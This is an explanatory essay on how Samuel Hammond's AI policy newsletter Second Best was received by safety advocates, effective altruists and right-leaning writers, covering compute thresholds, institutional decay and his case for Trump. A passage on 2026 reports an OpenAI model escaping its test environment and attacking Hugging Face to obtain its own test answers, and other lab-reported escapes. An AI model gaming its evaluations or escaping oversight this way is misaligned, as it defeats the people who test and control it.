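# Reception and influence of Samuel Hammond's Second Best in AI policy debates

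## What Second Best argues, and where it stands between accelerationists and safety advocates

Second Best is a Substack newsletter by Samuel Hammond, a Canadian-born economist who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank in Washington. His essays on artificial intelligence are mostly about how the technology will affect governments. He wants close federal oversight of the few companies that train the most capable models (the frontier labs), along with deregulation of much of the rest of the economy. This places him between accelerationists and safety advocates, who usually oppose each other in American AI policy.

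Hammond came to AI from social policy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he has worked as an economist for the Canadian government, held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where he remains a senior fellow. His essays for American Affairs, a policy journal, reflect this shift. "Cost Disease Socialism" is about the rising price of health care, housing and education, while "Common Sense on AI" discusses the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to the training of large models. FAI's AI program began in April 2023, as Hammond recalls in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026). He was already writing about AI in *Second Best*, where *Before the flood* (2022), a set of "ruminations on the future of AI",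 appeared on December 6, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan recommended it that week, complaining only that Hammond did not go far enough.

"Second best" is a term from welfare economics. If an economy doesn't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others may make matters worse, so policy has to start from the world as it is. Hammond uses the phrase more loosely in the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series from the newsletter that FAI republished. There he sides with the strand of liberalism that expects no ideal solutions, "only second-best trade-offs".

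Accelerationists want companies to develop and spread AI quickly, with little new regulation. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the online movement associated with this view. AI safety advocates prioritize preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, usually through oversight of its developers. Many of them belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Hammond has ties to both groups. He was an anarchist in his teens, grew up on the internet futurism that e/acc descends from, and says he still broadly shares the accelerationists' view of the long-term future. He is also listed as a mentor at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers.

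### From cheap information to a weaker state

Hammond (2023) subtitled *AI and Leviathan* "the institutional economics of an intelligence explosion". The part that FAI republished in August 2023 opens with a thought experiment in which cheap x-ray glasses become available to everyone overnight. People could give up on privacy and get used to nakedness, or they could line their walls and underwear with lead. Or the state could ban the glasses and build an inspectorate to find them. A general agreement not to use the glasses would not hold, because each person gains from wearing a pair whatever everyone else does. Everyone therefore ends up with glasses, even if everyone preferred the world without them.

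Hammond means this almost literally. A big enough neural network recovers whatever signal the noise contains, and doing so gets cheaper each year. Software can identify people by their gait, infer what someone is typing from the sound of the keys, and detect bodies in a room from disturbances in the Wi-Fi.

Hammond next borrows from Ronald Coase, the economist who explained why firms exist. A company that uses a contractor has to find, bargain with and monitor that contractor, and when this costs too much, it does better to hire and supervise its own staff. Hammond applies the same reasoning to the state. Governments tax pollution, for instance, because the people who breathe the air cannot practically negotiate with each polluter. If the cost of searching, bargaining and monitoring falls steeply, today's division of labor between agencies, companies and citizens loses its rationale. His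 best evidence is a study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They used the fact that railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, and found that politicians' growing ability to monitor distant officials was an important driver of bureaucratic growth.

Two outcomes are then possible. In the first, the state tightens security. Most people will not misuse AI, but a small minority can bring stricter rules for everybody, as nineteen hijackers did at airports in 2001, and the security measures outlast the fear. If AI creates risks of that kind everywhere, more and more shared places will be run like airports, and at the extreme the state will restore order with a Chinese-style panopticon. In the second, the state fails to adapt, and private organizations take over protecting people and settling their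 disputes.

Hammond expects the American government to lose functions by default. Constitutional rights bind the government but leave private parties mostly free, so the most intrusive monitoring will move to employers, landlords and platforms. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a defendant, but nothing practical would stop an employer from analyzing a secret recording of an applicant's face. Companies also adopt AI faster than agencies do. In the third part of the series, Hammond cites New York, where by his figures taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and private platforms with their own ratings replaced a public commission as the real regulator. He then extends the trend to 2045 in what he fairly calls informed speculation. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push commercial disputes into private arbitration,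 the tax authority's audit rate collapses, and cities reincorporate as company towns.

The railroad and telegraph study does not really support that default. In that study, easier monitoring enlarged the state, while Hammond predicts that making monitoring easier still will shrink it. He acknowledges that the effect could go either way. He expects the state to shrink because he thinks companies will adopt AI much faster than government and face fewer legal limits on its use, but he supports this with plausible examples and little measurement. He does not welcome the outcome. He wants government to stay inside what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor", where state and society are each strong enough to check the other, by using AI itself and giving up functions that AI makes obsolete. Hammond later returned to the theme in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*,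 an academic paper with J. B. Bullock and S. Krier, which *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) lists among its references.

Hammond thinks AI safety debates have "an enormous blind spot". Whether people worry about lost jobs or a hostile superintelligence, he writes, they ask what AI will do directly and overlook what it will do to institutions. He compares this to the internet safety discussions of the early 2000s, which focused on identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation and missed the internet's effect on politics, including the fall of governments in the Arab Spring. He put the point another way in *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview from the summer of 2025. Even if engineers solve alignment and every AI does what its user asks, he said, an ex-boyfriend could still set an agent to torment a woman indefinitely, and people with AI lawyers could still flood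 the courts with lawsuits.

One well-chosen precedent proves little, and a safety advocate can reply that institutional decay hardly matters if a superintelligence kills everyone. Hammond answers with the last scene of his 2045 scenario, in which engineers in a free city in California have finished training a vastly superhuman model. They know the danger but want to switch it on anyway, and no remaining government is strong enough to stop them. By then, AI's indirect effects have removed the institutions needed to manage the direct risk.

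### The ninety-five theses

"Ninety-five theses on AI" followed in 2024. Where the Leviathan essays build one long argument, the theses are single sentences, often with no support at all, under ten headings:

1. Oversight of the labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is prudent.
2. Most other proposed AI regulation is badly designed or premature, because the thing to be regulated keeps changing.
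3. Progress is speeding up. Language models trained on human text level off near human ability, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, will carry them past it.
4. The quarrel over open-source models is mostly a distraction, and mostly about Meta.
5. "Accelerate or decelerate" is a false choice.
6. The spread of AI is inevitable; a single unified superintelligence is a goal that two or three American companies have chosen.
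7. Technological transitions bring down political regimes, and American bureaucracy needs deep reform to survive this one.
8. New institutions arrive as package deals, so nobody gets to keep liberal democracy unchanged and add AI to it.
9. Calling AGI risk science fiction shows a lack of imagination.
10. Biology is an information technology, and full control over it is achievable.

The seventh and eighth headings restate *AI and Leviathan*. The policy is mainly in the first two, where different theses would appeal to different camps. Safety advocates would have little trouble accepting that testing and disclosure requirements for training runs costing over $100 million are neither regulatory capture nor a serious barrier to entry. They would also accept Hammond's defense of the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense and that the Biden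 administration used in 2023 to require reports from frontier labs. They would likewise agree that superintelligence is dangerous and destabilizing even if alignment turns out to be easy, and that within two years even many open-source supporters would consider frontier models too dangerous to release openly.

An accelerationist would agree with four other positions in Second Best. Hammond calls for "comprehensive deregulation across most sectors" alongside his targeted rules. He says states should not create a patchwork of AI safety laws. He argues that no major open model had yet proved dangerous, while the benefits of releasing models such as Llama 3 were immense. He also objects to the Biden administration's directive on federal agencies' use of AI, arguing that extra layers of process slow adoption and raise the risk that government fails altogether.

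Some of the theses would appeal to few people in either camp. The oddest is that the worse one expects AI to go by default, the more one should favor a second Trump term, because Trump was the higher-variance candidate. Hammond expanded on this idea in "The EA Case for Trump 2024". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, scored the whole list.

### One position or two

Hammond combines the two agendas by applying each to a different target. In the 2025 interview he said that if he could do two things at once, he would impose more rigorous oversight and AI-specific safety standards on the labs and declare a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most sectors. He thought the moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress was based on a mistake, because the laws that slow AI's spread are mostly older ones on health care, finance and education. His usual example is drug approval.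 Even if a computer model could one day predict a drug's effects without human trials, the law would still require trials in three phases, and the regulator would have to wait for Congress to change it.

Much of this follows from the premise of *AI and Leviathan*. Legislatures wrote existing laws expecting patchy enforcement. Software that catches every violation at almost no cost would make those laws far harsher even if their text stayed the same, so Hammond concludes that there have to be fewer of them. The labs, by contrast, are few, their largest training runs are enormously expensive, and government can single them out without affecting anyone else. This is the case for a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In the theses, which the Foundation for American Innovation also republished, Hammond calls such a threshold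 "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", though only as a temporary measure. He contrasts it with use-based regulation, which governs what people do with AI and which he thinks tends to reach much further, as in the EU's AI Act. Writers on the right have contested the thresholds.

Under the fifth heading of Second Best, Hammond describes innovation as a search down branching paths, where the choice of path usually matters more than the speed, except when speed leaves no time to change course. On this view, faster drug discovery is compatible with a slower approach to superintelligence. He has applied the same reasoning to his own proposals. His proposed "Manhattan Project" was for AI safety research, and he told the Center for Humane Technology that a secret government data center built to create AGI would be very dangerous, and slower than leaving the work to companies.

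So the position is consistent, not a compromise, but it depends on danger staying concentrated in a few expensive models, and Hammond himself doubts that this will last. He wrote in the theses that the most dangerous models would be costly "at least initially", and in his 2045 scenario cheap computing eventually breaks the safety regime. By then, deregulation on the scale he wants would be hard to reverse. His foreign policy also conflicts with the oversight he supports. In the interview, his first recommendation was to do "whatever it takes" to keep the American and Western lead in AI, and a lab that wants fewer checks can cite that line. He also said that the companies able to build superintelligence are few enough to coordinate, as countries have over nuclear weapons, but he did not explain whether coordination or keeping the lead should take priority when they conflict.

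The package also has no obvious coalition behind it in Congress. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to constrain the pace of AI development, and another of members of both parties who want to speed up its adoption. He favors the second group, whose members he calls "pragmatic." Hammond would need votes for oversight from the first group and votes for deregulation from the second.

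### What had changed by 2026

Hammond's views shifted most on loss of control. In his 2023 scenario, alignment became easier as models grew, and the largest were "eminently controllable". In 2025 he still held that the most powerful language models were far more controllable than those of two or three years before. But in August 2026 he opened *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* with Goethe's poem about an enchanted broom that will not stop fetching water, and wrote that it captures the current state of alignment. He cited incidents from that summer as evidence. An internal OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its own test. Its agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone noticed. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot had also reported escapes.

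This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Hammond had warned in the theses that people were dismissing the dangers of reinforcement learning too soon, and in 2025 he expected it to bring "a whole host of other problems". He has also kept some distance from the most alarmed reading. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's did, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

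His use of "superintelligence" has changed more. In 2024 it meant one unified system, which humanity could decline to build while still using AI to cure diseases. By November 2026, when FAI renamed its AI program after the term, Hammond was applying it to persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects, a definition he thinks today's frontier models meet. Part of the difference is vocabulary, but the new usage also replaces the question of whether to build superintelligence with how to govern it. Hammond has also begun to give AI consciousness more attention. The theses predicted that artificial minds were more likely to lower the moral status of humans than to gain moral status themselves. In May 2026 he published *Time to Take AI Consciousness Seriously*, though he began it with a warning that people readily see minds where there are none.

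Hammond is still concerned with institutions and still pays attention to hardware. In August 2026 he published a piece on strengthening export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, chiefly to China. He now sounds more careful about the government's own use of AI. In 2024 he treated added oversight of federal adoption as a danger in itself, but in the November announcement he cites FAI work on the risk that untested agents on government systems could carry "secret loyalties". Testing them would require some of the process he used to complain about.

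## How AI safety and effective altruist writers have responded

Zvi Mowshowitz answered Hammond's ninety-five theses one at a time in 2024. He agreed with 71, disagreed with 23, and was undecided on one, about consciousness. Some of the 71 are close to plain facts and others claim only that something "may" happen, so he estimated that he agreed with about 60% of the less trivial statements.

### Where Mowshowitz agreed and where he did not

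Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond most firmly about the frontier labs. He is wary of regulating anything, AI included, but he called the case for overseeing these labs overwhelming and wanted Hammond's sentence on compute thresholds publicized as widely as possible. Like Hammond, he prefers such thresholds to use-based regulation, which would oblige the government to check on everyone's use of everything and, he thinks, end in universal surveillance. He also defended compute as a measure of danger. He wrote that it is rough but that its mistakes do little harm, as when a company spends a fortune on a weak model and has to test it anyway. This defense omits the more worrying case of a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. Hammond at least allowed for change by calling the threshold temporary.

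He agreed with Hammond that safety tests would not entrench the big companies, and added that the concern should be failing one. He would have preferred a new law but accepted the Defense Production Act as a legal basis, mainly because Congress was not passing anything.

His low opinion of Congress also shaped his view of the states. He mostly shared Hammond's wish to keep them out of AI regulation, but he saw a strong "second-best" argument (his phrase) for California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. He argued that somebody had to act and nobody else yet would, using the newsletter's own style of reasoning against one of its conclusions.

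Hammond's complaint that safety debates ignore institutions does not fit Mowshowitz very well. Mowshowitz agreed that AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning could destabilize most American institutions, and wished Hammond had put it more strongly. But he wrote that if AI advances far enough to undo the assumptions behind liberal democracy, their loss will probably be the least of our problems. Hammond also wants Congress to keep pace with AI, but Mowshowitz thought it could not, and hoped only that it would get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react.

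Hammond and Mowshowitz disagree most about jobs. Hammond's theses describe a future in which AI makes workers more productive and demand for labor keeps rising, and they link technological unemployment to a collapse of capitalism. Mowshowitz expects AI mostly to replace people in the areas where it advances most. He argues that people who lost jobs to machines in the past could find other work, but a general enough AI would take those other jobs too, and he sees no reason this would require capitalism to collapse. He expects some demand for humans as humans to remain, within limits. The dispute depends on whether enough work will remain that only people can do, and neither writer offers much evidence on that.

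Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone could decline to build superintelligence. He accepted that only a few companies were pursuing it in 2024, but wondered how long that would last as the pressure grew. He found Hammond's warning about reinforcement learning oddly worded, gave it perhaps a 40% chance of being true, and counted it as a disagreement. That estimate looks low after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

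### The forecast about open models

Mowshowitz's first strong disagreement was with Hammond's forecast that within two years many open-source advocates would come to see frontier models as too dangerous to release openly. Mowshowitz thought the advocates would keep supporting open release at least until an actual catastrophe, even if the models had dangerous capabilities. He opened a prediction market on the question. His own estimate before anyone had traded was about 25%, taking "many" to mean roughly half.

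The two years ended in 2026. That July, 25 signatories published a letter defending open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, which also reports the letter's warning against "premature restrictions". By August the letter had more than a hundred signatories. That month, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander described the coalition as strong and totally convinced of its cause, even though the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

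The danger may have come sooner. In late September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, already posed a major cyberattack risk. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. So Hammond was roughly right about the capabilities, and Mowshowitz was right that advocates of open models would not change their minds because of them.

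A letter signed by companies is an imperfect test, though, because a signatory can oppose premature restrictions and still think some models should stay closed. Hammond's forecast was also about frontier models, and Alexander estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. A supporter of open models could defend GLM-5.3 and still not want the weights of Anthropic's strongest system on the internet. Some advocates do want openness at the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, from 2025, argues that it should be the default. Based on public evidence, 25% still looks like the better forecast.

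Hammond treated the open-source quarrel as largely a matter of Meta's interests. Mowshowitz, who opposes the open-source advocates, told him to give them credit for deep philosophical views and for hoping to catch up with the leaders one day. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi, an academic who depends on open models for research, finds plenty of self-interest but does not center it on Meta. Nvidia gains when many customers train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Hammond was right to look for commercial motives, but "mostly about Meta" was out of date by 2026, because Nvidia's chief executive led the campaign and the best open models were Chinese.

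Some AI safety writers have, for their own reasons, reached a view similar to Hammond's broader claim that the open-source dispute is mostly a distraction. Alexander says that most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral, and he is neutral too. He argues that criminals who misuse open models will cause visible damage and that governments will then react, probably too strongly. A superintelligence planning a takeover would give no such warning, so he thinks advocates should save their political capital for that threat. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety writers publish, danielms (2026) makes a related case in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. The writer, who works for a company that serves open models, wants to stop frontier development, arguing that the immediate danger is AI that improves itself, which nobody can achieve with today's open models. Neither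 writer was replying to Hammond.

### The case for Trump in effective altruist terms

"The EA Case for Trump 2024" had a much rougher reception. Hammond, who does not consider himself an effective altruist, thinks utilitarianism neglects the special obligations that come with family, profession and country, but is the right tool for public decisions that affect millions of people. So he asked readers to imagine casting the deciding vote, set aside their distaste for Trump, and compare only what each administration would change.

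Much of the essay is about growth. Hammond cited an estimate by the economist Tomas Philipson that the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which introduced drug price controls, would lead to 135 fewer new drugs through 2039, and noted that Kamala Harris had pledged stricter controls. He contrasted this with Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's vaccine program, which he said directly saved 140,000 American lives. He admitted that immigration was arguably the hardest issue for his side.

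Hammond argued that AGI might arrive during the next presidency, in which case the response to it could matter more than everything else in the essay. Its dangers were still mostly theoretical, so no large group was already suffering from them and lobbying for relief. He then drew on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. He reasoned that a party of interest groups will focus AI policy on bias and discrimination and protect incumbents who resist reform, such as teachers' unions, while a party that acts on ideas can prepare for a danger nobody is lobbying about. He cited Operation Warp Speed as proof, since no lobby had asked for a vaccine preparedness policy. He added that voters had not split by party over AI safety, and that the people he had met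 on Project 2025's AI committee took AGI seriously.

The theses had already given a second argument, that a pessimist should prefer the higher-variance candidate. The argument can hold if the future goes well only when events turn out better than some threshold, and everything below it is about equally disastrous. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation below the threshold, the chance of clearing it is about 16%. Doubling the spread without moving the average raises that to about 31%. For an optimist, who puts the average above the threshold, doubling the spread lowers the chance. Mowshowitz, who compared Trump with Joe Biden because Harris was not yet the candidate, could see the argument for people who think the default is doom. He still preferred Biden, who had issued an executive order on AI that Trump had promised to repeal. In terms of the example, he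 thought Trump would lower the average as well as widen the spread.

On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter conceded in a long reply that the section on medical innovation was the essay's best, but objected that the essay left out factory farming. It also discussed global health only through medical innovation, although the commenter's strongest argument for Republican presidents was PEPFAR, the HIV program that George W. Bush started and whose funding Trump had reduced. The commenter considered American housing and tax policy negligible compared with factory farming and global health.

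Hammond had written that personal character matters to a consequentialist only indirectly. One commenter replied that a president's decisions resemble the party's average in ordinary times but depend on the person in a crisis, and that crises matter more as AGI approaches. The commenter added that people who lie easily are hard to coordinate with. A second critic thought that Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, with fake electoral certificates in seven states, outweighed the rest of the case because it put the United States among countries at real risk of autocracy. Hammond can't easily treat damage to institutions as a side issue, because he believes that the quality of a country's institutions will largely decide how it comes through the AI transition.

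The first commenter also objected to the idea that America has to reach AGI before China. The commenter doubted that a government should be urged to be first to build a technology that might destroy humanity, and called the spread of this idea the most likely way for effective altruism to do net harm. The commenter added that the Biden administration had already done useful things on AI safety, mainly the order that Trump meant to repeal, and that Trump's side was not known to be offering anything better.

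Hammond had defenders in the thread. One argued that the order was too long and burdened with political compromises, and that its good parts would probably return under Trump even after a repeal. Another recalled that Harris had gently rebuked the British government's 2023 AI summit for focusing on existential risk, which supports Hammond's guess about where Democratic priorities would drift.

### "Too soon to tell"

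In *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, Panickssery (2025) revisited Hammond's essay and two others, by Richard Ngo and Richard Hanania, judging them only where events had supplied new evidence. Most of that evidence did not help Hammond's case. To show that AI safety was not a partisan issue, Hammond had linked to a poll in which 69% of voters, including 64% of Republicans, supported Biden's executive order. Trump repealed that order immediately on taking office, and three days later issued his own, which was about keeping AI systems free of ideological bias. Panickssery concluded that Hammond's arguments had not been very specific, but that Hammond did get the focus on China he wanted.

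Hammond replied that the results so far had come mostly "from the left tail" (the bad end of the range of possible outcomes), but that his official position was still "too soon to tell". By then, Hanania was calling his own vote a mistake.

Three months is a short time, and someone who bets on variance expects some bad outcomes, but the same defense could be made after any number of them. More time is less likely to resolve Panickssery's wider criticism that all three writers had relied too much on the habits of the Republican Party and too little on Trump himself. Hammond's AI argument is especially vulnerable to this criticism because it rests on a theory of how the two parties behave.

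*Second Best* recommended Trump to effective altruists, and the evidence from September 2026 mostly favors its critics. After leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development, Trump told Huang that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes the Defense Department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the campaign against effective altruism as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation.

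Hammond was right about the voters, however. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. He was wrong to expect the administration to follow them, though even there the record is mixed. *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump announced the new body and plans for an AI czar while still calling the fears a hoax. In October, a Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that it also assigned Michael to set up incident reporting.

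A defender of the bet could call that the right-tail outcome at last, but so far it consists of a commissioned report and a reporting system still to be built. Nobody can observe what a Harris administration would have done instead. These journalists were writing about Trump's policy, not Hammond's essay. Hammond did not return to the bet when he announced FAI's superintelligence program in November 2026. In that announcement, he gives "this and any future presidential administration" advice about terminology, which is to keep superintelligence separate from ordinary AI.

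### Interviews, a borrowed talk and a joint paper

Safety organizations have been more receptive to Hammond's work on institutions than to his electoral advice. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, interviewed him at length about how AGI would change economies and governments. The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast, later included the conversation in an end-of-year series of its host's favorite episodes from other shows, under the title *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. The interview and his role as a mentor at MATS gave him an audience among people he accuses of having a blind spot, though neither amounts to endorsement.

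The Center for Humane Technology's 2025 interview opens with two bad end states. In one, a handful of states and companies hold unprecedented wealth and power. In the other, everyone has that power, and the growing chaos makes the first outcome more likely. The Center looks for a "narrow path" between them, where power comes with matching responsibility at every scale. This framing is very close to the choice in "AI and Leviathan" between a surveillance state and a state that fails to adapt.

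Aza Raskin, one of the center's founders, has said that a TED talk on the narrow path borrowed from a talk of Hammond's. This is direct evidence that Hammond influenced an advocacy group with a large audience. But Raskin was referring to a talk, not the newsletter, so his remark does not show that anyone at the center was working from *Second Best*. Hammond took his own version of the image from Acemoglu and Robinson's "narrow corridor".

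"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" (2025) is the fullest academic treatment of the Leviathan argument. Hammond wrote it with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from the same corridor and describes the two ways a state can leave it. A "despotic Leviathan" uses AGI to watch and control its citizens, while an "absent Leviathan" loses its legitimacy to private groups that AGI has made powerful.

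The three authors then describe the danger at three levels of government activity. In individual cases, AGI could take over decisions that officials now make using their own judgment, such as whether to grant a benefit. Agencies built around people could become systems built around software. At the highest level, AGI could change how voters' wishes reach the government. This analysis is more precise than the newsletter, where Hammond mostly asks whether the state as a whole grows or shrinks. The three also take the risk of a state that is too powerful as seriously as the risk of one that is too weak. They propose technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that can adapt, but they develop these remedies less fully than the diagnosis.

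## How writers and think tanks on the right have responded

Writers on the right have mostly been friendly to Hammond's forecasts about American government. They have disagreed more about his wish to put frontier labs under federal oversight, though some leading opponents of such oversight were not responding to him.

### What readers and interviewers took from the essays

Balaji Srinivasan complained in 2022 that Hammond's *Before the flood* did not go far enough, and he directed his criticism at the government. He wrote that nobody selects the establishment for its skill with numbers, and that a four-year election cycle is too slow a feedback loop for a technology that advances daily. "We're asking priests to steer a rocket ship," he concluded, a comparison that gives little reason to assign government more work. Hammond shares his worry, but wants to reform the civil service, procurement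 and the structure of agencies so that government can keep up.

Hammond's next post on AI, "How to profit off AI", was more optimistic. He suggested that the disruption of institutions might prove to be one of the technology's greatest blessings if people managed it well. The podcast From the New World linked both posts in the notes to a conversation with him of more than three hours, recorded while he was still at the Niskanen Center.

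The libertarian-leaning think tank TechFreedom devoted a podcast episode to "AI and Leviathan". The listed topics include New Deal agencies in an AI world, Uber as a small regime change, and "Collapse as a feature, not a bug". The notes also refer listeners to earlier episodes on Chinese domestic surveillance and the collapse of complex societies, which are roughly the two bad outcomes in Hammond's series. Razib Khan, a geneticist and writer, interviewed Hammond about the ninety-five theses in an episode titled *I for one welcome our A.I. overlords*. Khan's summary focuses on the scale of the change, which Hammond compares to the printing press or, at the extreme, to photosynthesis. Neither set of notes mentions oversight of the labs. Show notes cover only part of a long conversation, but these suggest that the hosts were more interested in the forecast than in the policy.

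Tyler Cowen, the economist who leads the Mercatus Center, found the theses interesting but did not agree with them. One thesis cites Cowen's "paradox of libertarianism" for the claim that free markets and big government grew together.

By 2026 the question of who controls the labs was harder to avoid. According to The Blaze, Hammond told the conservative activist Christopher Rufo and his co-host Jonathan Keeperman on a BlazeTV program that year that the United States was very fortunate, because a friendly American company had been first to build a model, Anthropic's Mythos, that could in principle hack critical infrastructure. He said this gave the country time to repair its systems. Keeperman granted that the companies seemed to mean well, but asked whether the American government had any more control over the technology than China did.

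Hammond replied with the choice from "AI and Leviathan", saying the country was on a "knife edge" between a Chinese-style panopticon and anarchy. He wanted a state strong enough to enforce property, contracts and rights but still bound by the rule of law. He would not fully trust either governments or corporations, since democracies have committed genocide and corporations "just want to maximize shareholder value". The hosts liked the idea of a middle course, but it leaves open what powers the state should have over Anthropic, which was closer to Keeperman's question.

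### The essay with Jon Askonas

Hammond had given a more specific answer in 2023 in *Common Sense on AI*, which he wrote for American Affairs with the political scientist Jon Askonas. The Foundation for American Innovation posted a notice of it on May 21. They accepted that advanced AI carries real risks but wanted policymakers to count the harm done by safety measures too. They pointed out that the case for drastic measures relies on events with a tiny probability and enormous losses, so lowering the estimated probability slightly removes a great deal of expected loss. Small upward revisions also have a large effect, since raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2% doubles the expected loss.

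Some of the proposed remedies alarmed Askonas and Hammond more than the risks did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Askonas and Hammond feared that a global authority built to stop AI would be tyrannical and hard to get rid of.

They preferred to separate two kinds of progress. Building bigger models, the "vertical" axis, brings unknown and possibly existential risks, so they proposed shared safety standards and a government supercomputer on which researchers could study how large models work inside. Spreading existing models through the economy, the "horizontal" axis, brings smaller risks and large rewards, so they mostly wanted regulators not to interfere.

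Askonas and Hammond used spam as their example of a horizontal risk. The big commercial providers forbid spamming, so spammers would have to use open models, which were then several steps behind the best closed ones. Defenders would have better tools, provided regulation did not slow them down. They also wanted rules to stop powerful models from becoming open, and complained that Meta had got away with an "oops" when its LLaMA model leaked.

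The technology writer Jon Stokes replied within days in *AI Will Make Spam Worse*. He called the essay a sensible counter to "AI doomer alarmism" and endorsed its general approach of concentrating on foreseeable, manageable risks and not letting fear of an apocalypse justify a global, anti-AI Leviathan. But he objected to the recommendations on spam, phishing and disinformation, which do look like the weakest part of the essay. A spammer needs only a model that can write a plausible email, and an open model can do that long before it catches up with the frontier. The defenders' lead is also short, by Alexander's estimate.

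### Whether to single out the labs

The main dispute on the right is about the vertical axis. In *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, Hammond dismisses as "dogma" the idea that government should regulate only the uses or risks of a technology. He argues that such rules often reach further than a compute threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. A rule about AI in hiring or teaching, for example, applies to every employer or school that adopts a model.

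Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, responded to Hammond in May 2024, about a week after the theses appeared. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, he criticized the theses for misplaced negativity and overconfidence, especially about biology. But he agreed with what he saw as their three main ideas: reporting requirements for the largest models are basically fine, AI will require broad deregulation, and AGI could destabilize politics.

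Ball rejected the choice between regulating models and regulating uses. He favored regulating conduct, mostly through existing laws, on the principle that fraud is fraud whatever technology the fraudster uses. OpenAI had provided an example that day by demonstrating GPT-4o, a model that could guess a person's mood through a phone's camera. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but a teacher can legally judge a pupil's mood from their face.

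Hammond replied in the comments that Ball had illustrated Hammond's point about how far use-based rules reach. He agreed that conduct rules would be better, but said they were still broader than a threshold and had little to do with choosing which labs to oversee. Hammond's argument is stronger here, because laws against fraud or murder apply after someone has committed the crime and give the government no information about what an unreleased model can do.

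Ball made a stronger objection later in the thread on Hyperdimensional. He wrote that requiring approval for models above a compute threshold could create a central planning agency, and that licensing like that used for nuclear power would be the heaviest option available. Hammond replied that he opposed statutory regulation of frontier models and wanted only oversight under defense and national security authorities, with no formal pre-approval. Ball's misreading was understandable, because "Common Sense on AI" had suggested making companies declare large training runs and get approval before starting them. Hammond had either changed his mind in the intervening year or been deferring to his co-author.

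Even after the clarification, Ball said that oversight under national security authorities "sounds scary to me", and that he would rather companies informally alert the government if something problematic came up during training. He also rejected Hammond's claim that the open-source debate is mainly about Meta, arguing that the United States needs openness to set global standards and keep its technological lead. Hammond had described himself as at most an "institutional" pessimist before Ball apologized for perhaps wrongly calling him an AI pessimist. Hammond expected AI's long-run benefits to be overwhelming if the world avoided catastrophe, but thought regime change was quite likely after 2030.

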